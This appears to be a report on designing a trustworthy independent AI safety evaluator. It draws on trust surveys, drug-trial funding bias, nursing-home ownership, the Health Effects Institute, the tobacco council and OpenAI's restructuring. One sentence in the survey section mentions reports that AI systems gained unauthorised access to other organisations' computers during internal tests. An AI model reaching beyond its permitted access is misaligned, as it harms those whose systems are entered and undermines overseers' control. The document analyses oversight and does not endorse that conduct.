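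The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones and were more willing to prescribe a drug after a rigorous trial. But if a drug company had funded the trial, they rated it as less rigorous, had less confidence in the result and were less willing to prescribe the drug. NEJM Clinician reports that they had the most confidence in trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, the main US government funder of medical research. Aaron Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that doctors marked down company-funded work by similar amounts whether the study was good or bad.

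According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), the researchers found this worrying because they thought a trial's rigour should matter more than who paid for it. But *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* cites several studies in which industry-funded trials reached positive conclusions more often than others, and internal company documents that show selective reporting. Doctors reading a summary can't tell whether the company left out an unfavourable result, so it is reasonable for them to trust even a large and careful industry-funded trial somewhat less. Rating the trial's design as weaker is harder to justify, since the doctors could see the design for themselves.

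The same reasoning applies to AI evaluations. Suppose evaluators examine ten models, five of which are dangerous, and detect the danger in four. Six models get a clean report, and five of them are safe. If the labs can get half of the bad findings removed, eight models get a clean report, but still only five are safe. A reader who can't tell which evaluators let labs remove findings should have less faith in every clean report, including those from evaluators who would never allow it. Honest evaluators therefore lose credibility by keeping their terms with the labs secret.

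Readers don't always react to funding, though. In another randomised experiment, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of an invented antipsychotic about equally reliable whether or not they learned that industry had paid for it. They were more critical when the drug appeared to work. The researchers noted a "striking discrepancy" between these judgements and the psychiatrists' stated attitudes to drug companies. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a three-arm experiment with general practitioners, likewise found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence. A safety organisation should still say who pays for its work, but it should expect some readers to overreact to the disclosure and others to ignore it.

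### Whom the public trusts with AI

AI companies do badly in almost every recent survey, including one commissioned by an AI company. Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov ask 51,993 people in the United States, aged 16 and over, whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. In the survey, conducted in November and December 2025, only 15% trusted AI companies, compared with 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts. The low figure for companies is more believable because it reflects badly on Anthropic itself. The higher figure for experts is more convenient for Anthropic, which has proposed mandatory independent testing of frontier models.

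The British public also prefers outside regulation of AI safety to leaving it to the industry. YouGov polled Britons after reports that AI systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during internal tests. It found that 61% supported stricter government regulation of testing, while only 24% favoured self-regulation. DIGIT reports another UK survey in which over 75% wanted government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, to oversee AI safety.

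Few surveys distinguish universities from nonprofits, the comparison a founder would most like to see. An exception is the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which reports a survey of 2,000 American adults from September and October 2025. The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. When asked whom they would trust most for guidance on AI safety, 69% of respondents named AI researchers at universities or nonprofits, or international bodies, while one in five trusted nobody. The full results, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), list university researchers first, then international bodies, then nonprofit researchers.

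The British public seems to trust scientists in general only slightly more when they work at universities than when they work at charities. In Ipsos' *Views on scientists and researchers*, based on a 2025 survey, 87% of people trusted scientists at universities to follow the rules of their profession, and 84% trusted those at charities. Trust was 69% for government scientists, 60% for those at pharmaceutical companies and 48% for those at other private companies. Since 2019, it had fallen by seven points for government scientists and nine for those at other private companies, and had changed little for the rest.

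Universities also came first in an older American survey. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) reports that 50% of Americans trusted university researchers to build AI and 49% trusted the US military. The question was about building AI, not giving advice on its safety, so we can't tell from the newer figures whether the universities' lead has grown.

Opinions of government depend more on the place and the question. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, national regulators came a very close second to international scientific organisations as people's choice to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. Yet McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* that 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, slightly more than the 59% who lacked confidence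 in companies to develop and use it responsibly. The survey was done in 2024, before the change of president. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), people in Southeast Asia have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. A government institute may therefore start with a good reputation in one country and a poor one in another.

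The wording of survey questions matters a great deal. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and none of the above. "None of the above" was the most popular answer. More than half of those who chose one of the arrangements picked a partnership. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could equally mean that people distrusted every option listed, or wanted a university or a nonprofit, which the survey didn't offer.

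"Independent experts" has the opposite problem, because the wording almost leads respondents to approve. They may have pictured a professor with no ties to the industry, and might have answered differently about an evaluator that the lab pays or a nonprofit whose donors own shares in it.

### What AI researchers think

AI experts are not much more trusting than the public. McClain and colleagues also surveyed AI experts in the United States, and 55% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The figure was 60% among experts at universities and 39% among those at private companies. Company staff may know about safeguards that outsiders can't see, or they may tend to think well of their own employers. The survey can't separate these explanations. University and company experts had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI, and 53% of all the experts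 lacked confidence in it.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey of AI researchers, with 4,260 respondents. A majority agreed that "The technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research". About two thirds thought that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. However, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, only 7.6% of those invited replied, and the survey did not ask directly which institutions respondents trusted.

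When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, only about 3% named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe such as human extinction. Another 4% named alignment and control. An organisation devoted to those dangers may therefore find that many of its scientific peers think it is working on the wrong problem, however honest its reports. The survey ran in mid-2024, and researchers' worries may have changed since then because AI has changed so much.

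### Reputation and honesty

These surveys show that people expect university researchers to report more honestly than company researchers, but not that they actually do. Few of the Britons who trust university scientists can have checked whether those scientists follow the rules, and the Gujarat experiment didn't compare universities with companies as auditors.

A founder can therefore gain some trust just by choosing a name and a legal form. A university affiliation or charitable status will reassure people immediately, whereas rechecking a fifth of the organisation's experiments costs money every year and few members of the public will notice. *Conditional Values* (2026) cites an argument by Busuioc and Maggetti that policymakers should want trust in AI to match its demonstrated trustworthiness, rather than just maximise trust. Trust did match trustworthiness in Gujarat, but both were low.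 The regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the old audits were unreliable.

### Rechecking without an agreed reading

The Gujarat scheme relied on a second measurement that everybody could accept. The colleges tested for the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors, with the same technology and standard procedures. Some AI safety work can be checked in a similar way. A second team can run the same test on the same version of a model and see whether it gets roughly the same score, allowing for variation between runs. It can also check whether the first team ran every test it had planned, and whether the published examples are typical of the full records. These checks require the first team to keep good records and the lab to keep the old version of the model available.

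Much of what readers want from a safety organisation is judgement, not a reading of this kind. Two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is deceiving its users or merely confused, or about which tests matter. A bonus for agreement could do harm here. If one team finds a danger the other missed, their reports will differ, and under Gujarat's pay rules the team that found it could lose money. Teams would learn to stick to the usual tests and reach the usual conclusions. This would be especially damaging because many evaluators already share the labs' assumptions. It seems safer to pay for rechecks of whether a team did the work it described, and to treat disagreement about what the results mean as a reason to investigate further.

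Random assignment is also harder to copy. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms a year working for hundreds of plants, and more firms volunteered for the new system than it could use. Only a handful of labs train frontier models, and few organisations are qualified to evaluate them, so even a randomly assigned evaluator would soon be assigned to the same lab again, and would know this in advance. A single new organisation also cannot impose such a system on the labs, but it can refuse to let a client's payment depend on the findings and can invite outsiders to repeat a random sample of its work.

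Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator was prepared to act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Where no regulator has comparable powers over AI models, a lab can release a model despite an accurate and alarming report about it.

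## Sponsorship, ownership and research bodies in other fields

Auditors in Gujarat helped their clients by writing down false numbers, but research can favour its funders even when every number is correct. The best statistics on this come from medicine, because most clinical trial reports list their funders.

### Drug trials paid for by drug companies

The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The review covers more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 studies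 with other sponsors found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored studies would.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% confidence intervals run from 17% to 37% for results and from 19% to 51% for conclusions. But the reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had four papers on side effects, which is too few to draw a useful conclusion.

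The reviewers found no difference between company studies and the others in how well they randomised patients, concealed the next assignment from the staff enrolling them, kept track of patients afterwards or reported all their outcomes. Company studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment. A reader who scored the trials with a standard checklist would have rated the company studies slightly higher, so readers could not have spotted them by looking for sloppy methods.

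The checklist covers how researchers ran a trial, but much of a sponsor's influence comes earlier. A company can test its drug against a weak competitor, or against a strong one at too low a dose. It can choose the patients most likely to respond, or never publish a disappointing trial. Even without bias, the drugs that reach large trials ought to succeed more often, because companies drop those that do badly in early tests.

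The innocent explanation, that companies have better drugs, can't account for everything. In company studies, the conclusions were 17% less likely to agree with the study's own results, and having a better drug doesn't make anyone describe the data less accurately. But that finding rests on six papers, so it is much less secure than the main one.

Newer figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials at least partly funded by industry. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of trials that industry funded alone and 80% of those it funded jointly with others. Companies may share the cost of trials they are less confident will favour their product, so this doesn't prove that a second funder reduces bias from the first.

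Publishing the full protocol made no clear difference to how often trials favoured the sponsor. Researchers had done so for 359 of the 409 trials, and 90% of these favoured the sponsor, compared with 84% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A published protocol lets readers check that researchers did what they planned, but it doesn't show whether the plan was a fair test.

A frontier lab has similar opportunities. It can give evaluators the version of a model with the strongest safeguards, ask them about dangers it expects the model to handle well, and limit them to two weeks. The evaluators could then work carefully, report everything they found and still reassure people too much. The choice of questions may matter just as much as the power to edit the report, which is what founders tend to worry about.

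### Private equity and nursing homes

Economic theory predicts that owners who keep the money they save will skimp on quality when buyers can't see it. This is hard to test because good and bad owners may buy different businesses and attract different customers. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) deals with both problems unusually well.

They studied American nursing homes bought by private equity firms. These firms typically buy a company mostly with borrowed money, try to raise its value and sell it within three to seven years. Their managers usually keep 20% of the profits. Nursing home customers have difficulty protecting themselves. Patients are frail and tend to go to the closest home, the government provides about three quarters of the average home's revenue, and earlier studies found that demand barely responds to published quality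 ratings.

The data covered about 12,400 for-profit homes and 4.2 million patients on short stays paid for by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of the homes. They tended to buy larger, urban homes with poor ratings, so a simple comparison with other homes would have been unfair. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared each home before and after its sale, and compared that change with what happened to patients from the same area in the same years.

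The remaining problem was that new patients after a sale were healthier than before, with less dementia and depression, which would make a home look safer than it was. To get around this, the researchers measured how much further each patient lived from the nearest private-equity home than from the nearest alternative. Someone who lives near a home owned by private equity is more likely to end up there, for reasons that have little to do with their health.

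Of the half of patients who lived relatively close to a private-equity home, 24% went to one, compared with 4% of the other half. The two halves were nearly identical in age, sex, marital status and measured illness, so any difference in their death rates probably came from the homes. Distance changed the choice of only about 20 patients in every 100, so the effect on those patients would be about five times the difference between the halves. If the closer half had a death rate 0.4 percentage points higher, for example, the effect would be about 2 points.

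Gupta and colleagues found that one in six patients died during their stay or within 90 days of leaving, and that going to a private-equity home raised this risk by 11%, or about two percentage points. A simpler before-and-after comparison had shown an increase of only 2%, but it adjusted only for patients' age and recorded illnesses, not for differences in health that the records missed. The researchers estimated about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years. The effect almost disappeared when they repeated the analysis with false, earlier sale dates, so the homes were probably not already getting worse before they were sold.

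Nursing assistants, who do most of the washing, lifting and helping people to the toilet, provided 3% less care per patient per day. The homes employed more registered nurses, who handle medical care, and the sickest patients did less badly than the rest. Healthier patients had the largest proportional rise in deaths, about 14%. Bills to Medicare rose 8%, and the homes' interest payments more than tripled.

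In one of the largest deals, the private equity firm Carlyle bought the nursing home chain HCR ManorCare for about $6.3 billion in 2007, three quarters of it borrowed. Four years later it sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion, and some of the homes' money then went to rent on buildings they used to own. The chain entered bankruptcy in 2018.

The study compared private-equity homes only with other for-profit homes, so it doesn't show that nonprofits are better. Other studies found less evidence of harm. A study of five chains in Ohio used a similar method and found little sign of declining quality, although it didn't look at deaths. Two studies found that private-equity homes did as well as others or better during the Covid-19 pandemic.

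For-profit organisations can behave very differently depending on what their owners need and when they need it. With the same stated public purpose, a public benefit corporation that does safety testing might have a patient owner, or it might have investors who expect to sell in five years and a loan to repay in the meantime.

### Danish companies that foundations own

An industrial foundation is a self-governing body that owns a business, such as the brewer Carlsberg, and never plans to sell it. The foundation usually has charitable aims, while the business tries to make money. In *Industrial Foundations in the Danish Economy*, Thomsen (2013) estimated that companies with such owners accounted for 5–10% of Denmark's economy, but most of its stock market value and research and development spending.

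*Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) found that, among the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992, the foundation-owned ones did slightly better than the rest. An economist might have expected them to do badly, since nobody who controls them gets rich when they do well. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) examined whether they also took a longer view, and reported that they borrowed less, replaced their managers less often, survived longer and rarely changed owners.

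These findings don't isolate cause as the nursing-home study does. Founders don't usually leave a failing company to a foundation, so these businesses may have started out stronger. Replacing managers less often could reflect patience or a board's reluctance to dismiss anyone. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) reviews a wider body of research, including studies from Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and the United States. It is favourable overall but warns that good governance "cannot be taken for granted".

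Foundations also pay for some of the research on foundations, such as the Carlsberg Foundation's project *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations*. Readers have reason to want to know this, given the drug trials, but the funding is not evidence that any finding is wrong.

These studies show that a business can compete for decades without owners who want to cash out, which removes one objection to putting an AI testing company under a foundation or a purpose trust. But they measure profit and survival, which a company can have without being honest, so we can't tell from the Danish evidence whether such a company's reports would be any more truthful.

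### Industry's share of AI research

In AI, researchers have mostly measured how much of the work companies do. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. University researchers increasingly depend on companies for models, computing power and jobs, but these figures don't show whether any result is wrong.

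*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) comes closer to measuring influence. It found that research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than university research. Company researchers concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on the social and ethical implications of AI. This is evidence that industry changes which questions researchers study, and it fits with the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which most AI researchers said that industry has too big a role in setting priorities. But the difference in topics could also arise because researchers who have a lot of computing power naturally study things that need it.

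Neither paper tests for biased findings. That would require comparing the conclusions of company-funded and independent researchers on the same question, as the Cochrane reviewers did. They could do so because hundreds of medical teams run similar trials and declare their funding. In AI safety, models change every few months, methods differ between teams, and often only one outside group has had access to a model. A new organisation could help make this comparison possible by recording who paid for each evaluation, who chose the tests and which version of the model was tested.

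In the meantime, we shouldn't assume that drug-trial figures, such as the 27% difference, also hold for AI safety. But a bias in which topics get studied may be enough to mislead people, as the tobacco industry discovered.

### The Health Effects Institute

In the late 1970s, American carmakers and their regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), both needed to know what exhaust fumes did to people, but neither would believe research that the other had paid for. In 1980 they launched the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit that funds and reviews studies of air pollution.

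The EPA pays half of the institute's core budget and the motor industry pays the other half. The industry's half came from 24 manufacturers in 1986, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), and from 28 by 2000. The institute's rules are mainly about keeping its sponsors at a distance from the science.

The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors of the Health Effects Institute have to agree on who joins its board, and board members can't be affiliated with any sponsor. Each side can therefore block a candidate who is biased against it. According to the institute, the board then appoints the scientific committees without consulting either side.

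A study then goes through two committees. The research committee invites proposals, has outside experts score them, picks the best and oversees the work. When the researchers finish, their report goes to the review committee, which had no part in choosing the study. Its members send the report to outside reviewers, ask for revisions and write a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses, which is published with the report. Separating the committees makes sense because people who have picked a study and followed it for three years will want it to have been a good choice.

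The publication rule covers all results, positive and negative. The Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) also commits the institute to releasing the underlying data, except where confidentiality prevents it, as with patients' personal details. The review committee must approve a report before it comes out and so can still hold one back, but the committee is made up of scientists with no tie to the sponsors.

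HEI also refuses to take or recommend policy positions, which helps it keep both sponsors but restricts what its staff can say. They can report that a pollutant kills people at a certain concentration, but they can't say that the legal limit is too high. A safety organisation with the same rule would have to leave it to others to argue that a lab should delay a release.

Sponsors keep some influence by advising on the five-year research plan, although the committees make the final choice. Sponsors can't suppress a result they dislike, but they can leave when their funding comes up for renewal every five years. According to HigherGov, a database of government awards, the EPA's current grant is worth $15 million and runs from September 2025 to August 2030.

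### Reanalysing the Six Cities study

The institute's best-known test came in 1997. In the Harvard Six Cities study, researchers had followed 8,111 American adults for 14 to 16 years and found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. An American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults found a 17% difference. When the EPA used both studies to justify new limits on fine particles, members of Congress and industry demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality.

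Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to arrange an independent reanalysis and offered it access to the data, and the Cancer Society then did the same. HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes what happened next in enough detail for another organisation to copy the process.

1. The board appointed a panel of nine experts to oversee the work. It ruled out anyone who had been involved in the original studies, but didn't automatically exclude people who had spoken publicly about the new limits. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of this kind of research.
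2. The panel advertised for a team. Thirteen applied, and it checked the best of them for advocacy on the limits, close ties to the original researchers and authorship of the EPA's own scientific review. It chose a group led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.
3. All the parties signed an agreement on access. The original researchers kept ownership of their data, and the new team used it on a secure computer system and had to return or destroy its copies afterwards. No one could pass the data on without the original researchers' consent.
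4. The team presented its plan for public comment before the main analysis. The original researchers answered technical questions but did none of the reanalysis.
5. A special panel from the review committee assessed the results, and HEI printed its commentary together with a response from the original researchers.

Krewski's team first checked a sample of the records and repeated the original calculations. For the Six Cities study, it got a relative risk of 1.28, which means that death rates were 28% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The original figure was 1.26. For the Cancer Society study, it got 1.18, compared with the original 1.17.

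The team then tested whether the result held up when it added factors that the original researchers had left out, from marital status to the hardness of the local water. Most made little difference, but the link between particles and deaths weakened when the team allowed for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, and when it allowed for the similarity between neighbouring cities. In the Six Cities data, the link weakened substantially when the team allowed for the fall in pollution over the years, though it remained statistically significant. The link was also stronger among people who hadn't finished high school.

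The reanalysis forced the critics to accept that the original numbers were right, and the EPA to accept that particles might not be the only cause of harm. The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) says the reanalysis confirmed the original findings, which is fair but leaves out the results that complicated them.

An AI evaluator faces much the same conflict between outsiders who want to check the evidence and an owner with good reasons to keep it private. HEI gave a few carefully chosen outsiders all the evidence under a contract and let them publish what they found. The owner gained a right of reply, which is much weaker than a right to edit.

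Speed would be a serious problem for an AI organisation that copied HEI's review. Harvard wrote to HEI in April 1997, the parties signed the access agreement in March 1998 and the report came out in July 2000. The data on deaths in six cities were still relevant after three years, but a frontier lab would have replaced its model several times by then. Choosing people and negotiating terms took nearly a year, and an AI organisation could do both in advance, with a standing panel and an access agreement that the labs have already signed.

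### The Council for Tobacco Research

Cigarette makers also paid for a research body when scientists linked their product to disease. In 1954 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies worked with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, to set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that Hill persuaded them to fund science rather than shun it, because they could use it to spread doubt. The plan was to support sceptics and keep a controversy going.

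The committee's associate scientific director, Robert Hockett, had been the first scientific director of a foundation that the sugar industry created in 1943 to fund research supporting the industry's position, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

A board of outside scientists judged the council's ordinary grant applications, but the companies' lawyers could direct money to research that bypassed it. Bero, Barnes and colleagues examined internal documents from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson for *Lawyer Control of the Tobacco Industry's External Research Program* (1995). They found that lawyers had helped select "special projects", which didn't need to go through the board, and had looked for work that would be useful in lawsuits. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship*, a study of the tobacco company Philip Morris in Thailand, treats lawyers' critical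 role in the wider industry's dealings with science as well established.

The ordinary grants also helped the companies, even though many went to capable scientists doing honest work. Much of that work was on the basic biology of cancer and heart disease, and little of it directly tested whether cigarettes caused them. Even if every paper was sound, the companies could cite the programme as proof that they were investigating the question and that nobody yet knew the answer. An AI lab could similarly fund a lot of good research on distant or minor risks and none on the product it is about to release.

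Government funding didn't protect research from this kind of influence. When the US National Cancer Institute planned a programme on smoking, it invited tobacco companies to join the planning group. It assumed the companies wanted safer cigarettes, knew the product best and would have to make any changes. The programme's main goal became a less hazardous cigarette. Frontier labs also know their products best and would have to make the changes, so a public institute will find the same arguments for inviting them persuasive.

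### What made the difference

HEI's sponsors wanted different answers. Carmakers would object to a study that exaggerated the harm from exhaust fumes, and the EPA would object to one that understated it. The tobacco council also had several sponsors, but they all wanted the same answer, so having several did not protect against bias. A research fund supported by five frontier labs would have five donors with much the same interest in reassuring results. It would need another funder who loses something when a dangerous model is wrongly reported to be safe.

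A government funder may not have interests that differ from the labs'. The EPA had a legal duty to limit pollution, but a government that wants its own country's labs to win a race may welcome a favourable report as much as they do. Even the EPA's interests can shift. The entry for its current grant to the Health Effects Institute (HEI) lists both clean air and protecting American car-industry jobs as funding goals.

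Both bodies also had outside scientists, so a distinguished advisory board does not by itself show that an organisation is independent. HEI's research committee selects all of the institute's research, whereas the tobacco council's scientists controlled one budget and lawyers could draw on another. A founder who sets up an independent committee should therefore require its approval for every project, including work a donor offers to fund separately.

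Two cases can't show which of HEI's rules mattered, so copying them may not reproduce HEI's results. The two bodies differed in their funders, boards, committees and publication rules all at once, just as the audited plants in Gujarat got four changes together. People also remember these two because one turned out well and the other badly. There may be jointly funded institutes that failed, and industry-funded ones that did honest work without anybody writing about them.

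The sponsors were in different situations from the start. Carmakers that learned their engines were killing people could build cleaner engines and keep selling cars. Cigarette makers had no safe cigarette to sell, and they founded their council to create doubt, so better rules might only have led them to spend the money elsewhere. AI labs could resemble either industry. If evaluators find a fault that a lab can fix in a month, the lab has good reason to want to know about it. If they found that no model of that kind could be made safe, the lab would be in a position much closer to that of the cigarette makers.

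The evidence is also better for the tobacco industry's body than for HEI. Lawsuits and leaks made the tobacco companies' private papers public, so historians know what the lawyers wrote to one another. This account of HEI relies mostly on HEI's own publications. Its rules are public, and it published reanalysis results that were awkward for both sponsors. That is good evidence of independence, but it doesn't show what the sponsors wrote privately.

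## OpenAI: nonprofit control from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI is the longest-running test so far of whether a charity can control a company that builds frontier AI. Its directors have tried three legal designs since 2015, each giving investors a larger role than the last. Outsiders know an unusual amount about how these designs worked, partly because one founder sued the others.

### A charity that needed billions

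Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) reports that Musk and other backers pledged $1 billion to develop AI for humanity's benefit, free of commercial pressure. In early filings quoted by Fortune (2026), the charity described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It had no shareholders who could profit if it rushed out a product or kept a discovery secret.

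It also had no shareholders to ask for more money. Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, says in the interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* that it had raised only about $130 million by 2019. OpenAI's leaders decided that donations would never be enough, so they set up a for-profit subsidiary and kept the charity in charge of it. They told investors that the company might never make a profit and advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

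The charity also kept the final say over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any job a human can. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion over time, but its rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. The board could therefore refuse to sell AGI if it thought selling it would harm humanity.

OpenAI capped investors' returns to reserve the most extreme profits for the charity. For early investors, the cap was 100 times their investment. Microsoft would keep up to the first $100 billion earned on its initial $1 billion, and the charity would get anything above that.

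The cap made no difference unless OpenAI became fantastically profitable. We can see what it was worth by comparing it with the 26% of ordinary shares that replaced it in 2025. Suppose that investors and staff had put in $10 billion altogether, all of it with a 100-fold cap, and that the charity received 2% of the profits until they reached the cap. (The 2% comes from press reports in 2023.)

| Total profits paid out | Charity's share with the cap | Charity's share with 26% of the stock |
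|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

In this example, the charity does better with ordinary shares than under the cap until profits reach about $1.35 trillion, and much worse after that. OpenAI never published all the real caps, and later investors may have had lower ones, which would make the crossover come sooner. But the cap was meant for a world where AGI makes its owners immensely rich, and in that world the charity gave up a great deal.

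The 2019 design also moved OpenAI's staff from the charity to the company, where they could own a share of the profits. The non-distribution constraint still applied to the charity but no longer to the researchers.

### Five days in November 2023

The charity's board used its most important power once.

1. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that it had lost confidence in his candour. It didn't need anyone's permission.
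2. The directors gave few details, so staff and investors had to guess what Altman had done.
3. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor and main supplier of computing power, pressed for his return and offered jobs to him and his colleagues. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to accept.
4. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

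If the board had held firm, it would have kept legal control of a company with hardly any staff. Altman and his colleagues could have continued the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could dismiss them. So even directors who cared only about the mission had a reason to give in.

Chan Loui argues that the staff were loyal to Altman because they had a financial interest in the company, and points out that almost nobody was left to defend the nonprofit. In 2022 the nonprofit had about $19 million in assets and a board of part-time volunteers, while investors later valued the company at $157 billion. Money probably mattered, but employees may also have sincerely believed the board was wrong. They had worked with Altman for years, and the directors who wanted him gone wouldn't say why. A board with its own staff, its own lawyers and a prepared explanation might have kept more of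 them on its side.

The crisis also changed who sat on the board. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that it had lost three directors who focused on AGI safety.

### The agreement with two attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control. A PBC would run the business, and the charity would own a minority of the shares and fund work in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control. OpenAI (2025) still defended its conduct, telling California's attorney general that many of its critics' legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

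OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the foundation's stake as 26%, worth about $130 billion at the time, and Microsoft's as roughly 27%. Employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%. The restructuring replaced the caps with a warrant that gives the foundation the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that opposed the change, warns that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution might be safer for the public.

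The foundation owns 26% of the company, but its control comes from a separate class of share, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board.

The attorneys general made their consent conditional on about 20 commitments. The full terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar set. These matter most for safety:

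| Commitment | Weak point |
|---|---|
| The foundation alone appoints the company's directors. | Two thirds of the shareholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any year. |
| On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' money. | The rule covers directors, but employees make most of the daily decisions. |
| The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. | An unpublished document from September 2024 sets out the committee's powers in full. |
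| The company must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree, the foundation decides. | The foundation's board has to ask, and most of its members also run the company's board. |
| The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission or control. | Notice gives the attorney general time to object, but it isn't a veto. |

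The restriction on considering shareholders' financial interests goes further than ordinary PBC law, which requires directors to balance profit against the public purpose. But Not For Private Gain criticises it for not clearly covering other decisions where money and mission conflict, such as lobbying. The company must also publish OpenAI's charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI, and to help it instead. That promise isn't in the certificate of incorporation, so it doesn't legally bind the company.

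Critics also noticed that OpenAI's mission statement no longer mentions safety. The governance scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune that this would make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. The worry seems a little overstated, since the rule on directors' decisions names safety. But that rule tells directors to consider "only the mission", and a mission that doesn't mention safety leaves them more room to decide what it requires.

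### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a competitor. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI for breaking their commitment to keep it a nonprofit. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury in Oakland rejected Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the jurors found Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

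The court never decided whether the founders' early promises had created a charitable trust, or whether Altman and Brockman had broken it. The verdict also doesn't settle when other donors can enforce a charity's purpose themselves. Law scholars Murray and Andhov think the case shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to do this.

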